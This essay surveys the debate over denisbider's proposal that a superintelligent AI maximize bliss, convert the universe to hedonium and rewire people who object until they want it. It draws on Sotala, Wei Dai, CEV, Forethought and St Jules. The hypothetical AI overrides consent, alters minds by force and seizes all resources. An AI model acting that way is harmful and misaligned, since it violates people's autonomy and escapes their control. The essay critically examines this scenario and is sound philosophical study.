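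Other commenters pointed out that utilitarianism isn't simple either. Somebody has to decide how to count duplicate minds, how to compare infinite worlds, whether to use total or average utility, and whether a program feels more pleasure when it stores a bigger number in memory. A different answer to any of these questions can change the recommendation completely. Counting copies differently, for example, cut the value of bliss from 10,000,000 to 1,251. This is a serious problem for denisbider, who tells utilitarians to "shut up and multiply". The AI can't multiply until somebody settles these questions, and people mostly try to settle them using the intuitions they are supposed to distrust.

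### Happy lives or pleasure?

Effective altruists took up the argument because many of them think about the very long-term future and some are hedonistic utilitarians. One critic among them argued that maximizing pleasure is a good way to produce happy lives today only because nothing except living creatures can feel pleasure. With advanced technology, maximizing pleasure would no longer produce happy lives. An AI could simulate someone about to propose and then hearing yes, and run those few seconds in a loop. That would take much less computation than simulating the whole relationship. Simulating other people might also be wasteful, since each simulated person has to keep a mental model of everyone they meet. The critic would not want a universe full of butterflies, even if a butterfly sipping nectar turned out to be the most efficient source of pleasure.

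A hedonist could answer that pleasure may require consciousness, and consciousness may require something like a life. The critic responds that anyone who finds this reassuring has conceded that lives matter. If you would reject the butterflies even if they were possible, pleasure isn't fundamentally what you care about. This seems right, but it doesn't refute a hedonist who would accept the butterflies.

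Some commenters expected real hedonists to behave better than their theory requires. One hedonist promised to think for a long time before turning the universe into hedonium, and not to impose an outcome that other people working for a good long-term future would reject. This is reassuring about that person, but an AI that strictly followed premise 3 would show no such restraint.

The Qualia Research Institute (QRI) defends a redesigned form of wireheading that alternates between fast (energetic), slow (relaxed) and spiritual euphoria. Each kind would make the next easier to reach and temporarily weaken itself, so nobody would get stuck in one. QRI's two imaginary wireheads, Link and Leona, are highly motivated in the morning, creative and spiritual in the afternoon, and deeply relaxed at night. They keep learning, and they can sell what they discover about new states of consciousness.

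Earning a living matters in this scheme because QRI fears "pure replicators", minds that don't care how anyone feels and put all their resources into surviving and multiplying. People stuck in one kind of bliss would lose out to them. denisbider's AI would keep everyone safe, which removes the main practical reason for Link and Leona's routine. The routine would still add variety, but that is worth the resources only if repeated experiences count for less.

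### Does value grow in proportion to resources?

The most systematic recent treatment of the problem is *Better Futures*, a 2025 series from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the essay "No Easy Eutopia", Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is as good as a coin flip between the two.

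On a linear view, such as denisbider's, the value that a civilization can achieve grows in proportion to its resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest unused would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. They also argue that, on this view, one arrangement of matter must produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best future consists of as many copies of it as possible. The arrangement might be a planet with a long history, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

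This puts many of denisbider's critics in an awkward position. If their own values are linear, they too should want to fill the universe with copies of one thing, though it could be as large and varied as a planet. They disagree with denisbider only about what to copy. The wrong choice would lose almost all the value the universe could have held. "Happiness machines" would be the wrong choice if knowledge and friendship matter in themselves, and rich human lives would be if only experience matters.

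The alternative is a bounded view, on which value approaches a ceiling, and it fits common sense better. On a linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of a hundred billion free and happy people in our solar system. Someone who thinks the ceiling is low enough can choose the certain outcome and see no need to convert distant galaxies into anything.

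Moorhouse and MacAskill find it surprisingly hard to make such a view work. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, a great many alien civilizations are probably contributing to that value too. Humanity can then affect only a tiny stretch of the curve, where it is almost straight, so the view becomes linear in practice. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how the view counts bad things. Suppose one flourishing solar system is enough to get halfway to the ceiling. If the view scores good and bad separately, a single miserable star system among 10²² happy ones removes half the future's value. If it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, a future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly offset by happiness elsewhere, becomes mostly great with the addition of one flourishing solar system. Neither result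 is attractive, but rejecting both leads back towards filling the universe with one thing.

A future with a low score can still be a pleasant one. In the April 2026 *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse points out that our world with all harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value. A narrow target can also be likely to be hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares this to powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them.

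### A preserve for humans

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that an AI could turn almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium but set aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and their descendants could flourish for billions of years.

The invented budget shows why this deal looks attractive. If the AI reserves 1 per cent for varied lives, it can support ten of them, and total enjoyment falls by about 1 per cent, from 10,000,000 to 9,900,500. On Forethought's count of galaxies, the hedonist would lose only one part in 20 billion by giving up the Milky Way. The deal works best between a hedonist with linear values and people with bounded values, since one galaxy might give those people nearly everything they want. It does much less for a critic with linear values, who would get only one galaxy out of 20 billion.

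A strict maximizer would still refuse to spare even one galaxy if it could. A galaxy is a tiny fraction of the total, but it could hold a vast amount of bliss, and under premise 3 the AI must count all of it. Hedonists who lack the power to take everything have better reasons to bargain. One effective altruist who favours hedonistic consequentialism guessed, using admittedly made-up numbers, that people with that view might end up controlling one six-hundredth of all resources. They would gain enormously from a deal like Bostrom's. denisbider's AI already controls everything, so it has nobody to bargain with, and its goal gives it no other reason to spare a galaxy.

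## May an AI change people's preferences so that they want bliss?

denisbider's AI doesn't need to bargain with people who would refuse bliss, because it can make them want it. That is premise 6. The users who argued about it were often discussing three different claims, which are easier to assess under separate names:

- The guarantee: people would want bliss after the AI altered them.
- The prediction: people would want bliss now if they knew what it felt like.
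- The permission: the AI may alter people against their will.

denisbider asserts the guarantee and takes the permission for granted. Wei Dai made the prediction in the comments, but never endorsed the permission. The guarantee is true by stipulation, since an AI that can rewire brains at will can make anyone want anything. The prediction could be true without the permission, because people might choose bliss if they understood it and still have every right to refuse it.

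### What people would want if they knew more

Wei Dai suggested that a Friendly AI might work out what someone would prefer if they knew how wireheading felt, and might tell them they would choose it. This mattered on LessWrong because a well-known proposal for a Friendly AI's goal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV; Yudkowsky, 2004), relied on the same kind of inference. Under CEV, a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

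Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Handing Fred box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the step from Fred's request to box B a short-distance extrapolation, because Fred would readily agree if anyone explained the mistake. At a medium distance, Fred would need a long education before he agreed. At a long distance, he would find his own extrapolated wish incomprehensible.

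Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that extrapolates what people would want, mainly if they knew more, had considered more arguments, and understood themselves better, with some extra self-control. The AI then acts only where most people's extrapolated wishes agree. For example, it would stop another AI from turning everyone into paperclips, but would let people choose their own pizza toppings.

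If Wei Dai's prediction were true of nearly everyone, an AI following CEV could arrive at something like denisbider's heaven simply because informed people would want it, without assuming that pleasure is the only good.

CEV contains some protection against this. The AI is supposed to ask which of his desires Fred wants it to count, so he could exclude any desire that he would acquire only by tasting bliss. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to require much more agreement before doing something to people than before preventing something. In his example, there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. By the same reasoning, the AI should keep wireheading possible but not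 impose it. But later in the same paper, Yudkowsky treats the rule about agreement as one that the AI might or might not adopt.

### Anti-wireheading

On 26 January 2010, the day after denisbider's post, Sotala (2010), in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead*, argued against the idea that we might be wrong to refuse wireheading because our wireheaded selves would be glad of it. Sotala attributed this idea to Wei Dai, then added a correction at Wei Dai's request. The idea was much closer to denisbider's guarantee than to Wei Dai's prediction.

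Sotala replies that a changed preference doesn't show that the earlier one was mistaken. If someone doesn't want X, undergoes X and then wants it, X may simply have altered their brain. Because wanting and liking are separate processes, whether a wireheaded person wants to continue depends on how an engineer designs the procedure. The engineer could make people want nothing but wireheading, make them indifferent to whether it continued, or even make them want it to stop while they enjoyed every minute.

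Sotala then imagines "anti-wireheading", in which someone rewires a person to feel excruciating pain and to want it to continue. If the pain stops, the victim compulsively tries to get it back. Few people would say the victim has discovered that their old preference for not being in agony was a mistake.

The case shows that the guarantee can't justify the permission, even though the guarantee holds and the victim wants to continue. If wanting something afterwards were enough to justify an alteration, it would justify this one. The case doesn't refute Wei Dai's prediction either. Wei Dai pointed out that if an AI asked what people would choose if they knew how anti-wireheading felt, the obvious answer would be that they'd refuse.

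A hedonist can accept all this. Hedonists hold that agony is bad and bliss is good whatever the person wants, so they don't need the AI's alteration of preferences to justify anything. It only stops the objectors from feeling bad, which is roughly how denisbider presents it. But the hedonist then has to say that Sotala's person, who enjoys every minute and wants it to stop, is no worse off than a willing wirehead, provided the wish causes no distress. The AI would have no reason to grant that person's request, or even to alter their preferences. The hedonist's whole case for overriding people then depends on premise 1, that enjoyment is all that matters.

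### Sushi, ice cream and small steps

Sotala also defended the broader claim that people can be wrong about what they will like but not about what they want. Wei Dai replied with a list, mostly taken from another user, of eight ways wants can change. Wei Dai considered a change acceptable if it came from resolving a logical uncertainty, updating on new evidence or correcting an old error in reasoning, and unacceptable if it came from a new error or from unintentional physical changes such as brain damage. Wei Dai answered "it depends" for forgetting, deliberate physical modification and anything else.

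Wei Dai classed the prediction about bliss as updating on new evidence, and said that asking what an anti-wireheaded person would want was more like consulting someone with brain damage. But anti-wireheading and denisbider's alteration are both deliberate, so on a literal reading they both belong under deliberate modification. The list doesn't specify who has to intend the change, which is what matters to someone who refuses it.

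A commenter offered sushi as a counterexample to Sotala's thesis. Someone who doesn't want to try sushi gives in to a friend, likes it, and keeps eating it. We would ordinarily say they had been wrong about not wanting sushi. Another commenter explained that this differs from wireheading because the person who avoids sushi expects to dislike it and discovers that they were wrong, while the person who refuses wireheading correctly expects to enjoy it immensely.

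The commenter who raised the sushi case also described a committed vegetarian who is forced to eat beef. He likes it so much that he can't stop, although eating it distresses him. He has learned how beef tastes, but taste was never his reason for avoiding it, and he seems to have been right not to want it. In a similar example on Arbital, giving vegetarians pepperoni pizza because it would taste best to them is a way of failing to help them.

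In Wei Dai's example, you choose between two ice creams without knowing how they taste, and you pick the red one because you like red. An AI predicts that you would pick the blue one if you knew the flavours. Sotala agreed to switch, but only because the wish for the best ice cream hadn't changed. Someone who wanted the best ice cream that wasn't blue would stick with red. Similarly, someone might want the most enjoyable life that doesn't involve wireheading, and learning how good wireheading feels wouldn't change their choice.

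Wei Dai answered that people who know bliss would be the best possible feeling still don't know how good it would feel. Sotala conceded that learning this might sway a few people. The prediction may therefore be true of only some people, in which case CEV would find no agreement on universal bliss.

Informing people about bliss would also be difficult. Sotala argued that remembering a feeling doesn't recreate it. If the AI added a bare memory of bliss, with no emotional associations, the person would have the same information in a different format and no new reason to choose bliss. If it also added a longing to return, the longing alone might make the person choose bliss, in which case the AI would have modified them under the pretext of informing them. Wei Dai's side can reply that some knowledge naturally comes with motivation. Someone who has had a severe toothache understands why people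 avoid it better than someone who has only read about it. But it's hard to tell how much of the longing for bliss would be understanding and how much would be craving.

The most ambitious counterexample came from a commenter who argued that most people would welcome a slight improvement to their minds, and then another, until they were one step short of total wireheading and saw clearly that they should take the last step. The commenter called an upfront refusal "neurotic" and thought an AI would be right to fix it, as a doctor would treat a depressed patient.

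These steps are deliberate physical modifications, so Wei Dai's verdict would be "it depends". Sotala said elsewhere in the thread that the main problem with wireheading was the idea of "simply being and not doing anything else", and that being close to maximally happy nearly all the time would be much less of a problem for someone still motivated to do many different things. Sotala could therefore accept most of the series and refuse the step that took away the activities. If an earlier step had already removed the desire for activity, Sotala would presumably accept the last step too, but only because of the earlier one, so this wouldn't show that the original refusal was a mistake.

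Another commenter suggested that an AI should extrapolate people one change at a time, using only changes they want at that point, but then noticed that the result almost certainly depends on the order of the changes. For example, someone who would have accepted more contentment at the start might reject it after becoming more curious. A third commenter pointed out that CEV has the same problem, because the order in which people learn things affects what they end up wanting.

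A commenter pointed out that wanting something tomorrow doesn't prove that you want it today, but that you can still have false beliefs about what you want today. Sotala agreed and eventually gave up the broad thesis that people can't be mistaken about their wants. But an AI still can't show that someone's refusal was mistaken by changing their brain until they stop refusing, and this narrower point is enough to answer denisbider.

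### Consent

The user rwallace rejected sorting changes into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and argued that rewiring a person's brain is acceptable only with their informed consent beforehand, whether the proposal comes from a neighbour, a doctor, the government or a genie. This was a general policy, so rwallace would not forcibly reverse the process if Wei Dai were wireheaded either. Wei Dai replied that they might not disagree. Wei Dai thought people who hadn't tried wireheading perhaps shouldn't be so sure that they would refuse it, but had never proposed forcing anyone, and wondered whether rwallace was thinking of denisbider.

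This is the most direct objection to the permission, but the rule needs additions. When someone asked about people with extreme mental disabilities, who can't give consent, rwallace answered that it would be necessary to repair the disability first. Somebody then has to decide what counts as a disability, and the commenter who compared refusing bliss to depression would decide differently from rwallace. The victim of anti-wireheading would also refuse a cure, so the rule would leave them in agony unless it allowed others to undo an alteration made without consent.

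Consent doesn't guarantee a good result either. One commenter imagined Jane Doe, who wants to want to exercise, so she modifies her own preferences. She miscalibrates the change and spends the rest of her life on a treadmill, never wanting to get off.

A commenter on denisbider's original post quoted the plan to modify objectors and responded, "That is not friendly." The commenter argued that people want to control how their preferences change, even if that control is usually an illusion, and that offering to turn them into wireheads violates this wish. An AI could instead build tools to help people satisfy the preferences they have, and hedonists could still choose bliss. Conceding that control is usually an illusion weakens the objection, because the AI could presumably supply a better illusion. The objection is stronger if people want real control. The AI could delete that wish too, but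 the anti-wireheading case shows why deleting an objection doesn't answer it.

CEV offers only limited protection here. Yudkowsky thinks that when one human is trying to help another, the matter is settled once the person being helped has heard the argument and still disagrees, but he doesn't apply this rule to a superintelligence. He thinks a large majority of extrapolated people might accept a world in which people sometimes affect each other without consent, and he refuses to write a bill of rights into the initial design because he would get some of the rights wrong. As a safeguard, he suggests a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and switch the AI off. Compulsory bliss would therefore be ruled out only if enough extrapolated people, or the judge, opposed it.

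Jeff Kaufman's *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012) describes a more mundane version of the problem, in which people save up for fifteen years and have themselves wireheaded at 30, while a few holdouts refuse. If only happiness matters, the government may be obliged to wirehead the holdouts by force. Kaufman finds this repellent and considers counting people's current preferences instead. But a small child may demand a burning coal, and a foetus has no preferences, yet will suffer later if its mother drinks heavily. If future preferences count too, so does the wish of someone wireheaded by force to stay wireheaded. Kaufman can't reconcile these cases and suspects that happiness might be the right standard, in which case the intuition against force would be wrong.

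A commenter replied that Kaufman had picked the wrong comparison, because the child will want a healthy body whether or not the mother drinks, whereas the wirehead will want bliss only if somebody creates that desire. In the commenter's view, harming a future child would be like making someone desperate for wireheading and then refusing to provide it.

### Replacing desires with ones that are easier to satisfy

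A commenter on denisbider's post argued that preference utilitarianism wouldn't protect people who don't want bliss, even though its aim is to satisfy people's preferences. "You will be gone", the commenter wrote, and something that does want to be "a big integer" will take your place and use your resources more effectively. According to the commenter, both hedonistic and preference utilitarianism require this.

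The big integer is a jibe at wireheading, implying that bliss is just a large number stored in a brain. Someone replied that anti-wireheading must then be like becoming a very large negative integer, and asked whether the commenter would be indifferent between the two. Nobody would be, so bliss and agony evidently involve more than numbers. The reply is a good defence of the value of pleasure, but it doesn't answer the claim about replacement, which would be just as troubling if the replacement felt wonderful.

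Whether preference utilitarianism requires the AI to replace people's preferences depends on which preferences count. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone's wish to keep their present life has a strength of 100. The AI can frustrate that wish, then create and satisfy a wish for bliss with a strength of 1,000. If the AI adds up satisfied preferences and subtracts frustrated ones, leaving the person alone scores 100 and altering them scores 900. If it ignores preferences that exist only because of the alteration, leaving them alone still scores 100, but altering them scores −100.

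However, a preference utilitarian who uses the simple sum has no special reason to give people a wish for bliss, because any strong desire that is easy to satisfy would do, such as a desire to count blades of grass. One of Sotala's commenters recommended making one's preferences easier to satisfy, and another asked whether the ideal future self would be a rock. A rock has no preferences to satisfy, but a mind that strongly wanted to sit still would score very well. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case in 1984. Someone injects you with a drug that gives you, every morning, an extremely strong desire for another dose, and then supplies the doses. The injections bring no pleasure, and the desire brings no pain as long as you get each dose on time. The simple sum implies that this person has improved your life, which a hedonist can deny.

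The figures also depend on the AI being able to measure the old and new preferences on one scale. A commenter in Sotala's thread suggested judging each option by both sets of preferences and using the lower score. Suppose someone initially rates ordinary life at 10 and bliss at 2, and after the alteration would rate them at 4 and 12. The lower scores are 4 for ordinary life and 2 for bliss, so the AI leaves the person alone. But multiplying every number in a utility function by the same positive amount doesn't change the preferences it represents. If the second pair is multiplied by 0.1, it becomes 0.4 and 1.2, which are now the lower scores for ordinary life and bliss. The AI should then alter the person, although nobody's preferences have changed. It therefore needs something besides preferences to compare a person before and after the alteration.

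In 2024 Michael St Jules gave the most developed argument against treating desires as replaceable. He adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagines being happily married, with friends, a career in philosophy and a love of mountain biking. A pill would remove all these attachments and turn him into an obsessive, very happy reader of science. His new life would be real, unlike life in an experience machine. By assumption, the pill would raise his lifetime well-being, including the satisfaction of his desires. St Jules thinks the pill could still be worse for Arneson if he would rather honour his existing attachments.

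One could reply that people often neglect their future interests, and that others can reasonably point this out. St Jules answers that Arneson isn't neglecting anything he will care about, because without the pill he will never have the desires that would have made him glad he took it. St Jules supports this with the "Platinum Rule" that we should treat others as they want to be treated.

A commenter asked which moment the rule refers to. If it means the moment of decision, we should ignore changes of mind we can predict. If it means the preferences someone would have if we did nothing, we shouldn't warn a person who is about to swallow the pill by accident, because afterwards they would be glad they had swallowed it. St Jules was not fully convinced by the rule, but still thought that creating a new preference differs from weighing one a person has or will have anyway.

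That distinction leads St Jules to "preference-affecting" views, on which it is good to satisfy preferences but not to create satisfied ones. On some of these views, only preferences that will exist whatever the AI does matter, which rules out premise 6 as long as the objector's present wish counts. St Jules prefers a different kind, on which each outcome is judged by the preferences people would have in it. In its simple form, this doesn't clearly protect objectors. If the AI leaves them alone, they will prefer that, and if it alters them, they will prefer bliss, so both options are acceptable. St Jules acknowledges that some views of this kind permit replacement, and sets out to develop one that doesn't.

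A compromise is to give new preferences some weight, but let the AI change people's preferences only if the gain is large enough. One commenter suggested a similar rule based on personal identity: the more the AI changes someone's values, the less they remain the same person, and the benefit has to outweigh that loss. Either rule would protect people from a pill that made them slightly happier. But denisbider offers the greatest enjoyment possible until the universe ends, which would exceed almost any fixed threshold. A rule could protect people from an offer that large only by giving no weight to the preferences the AI creates, or by treating refusal as final however much they stand to gain.
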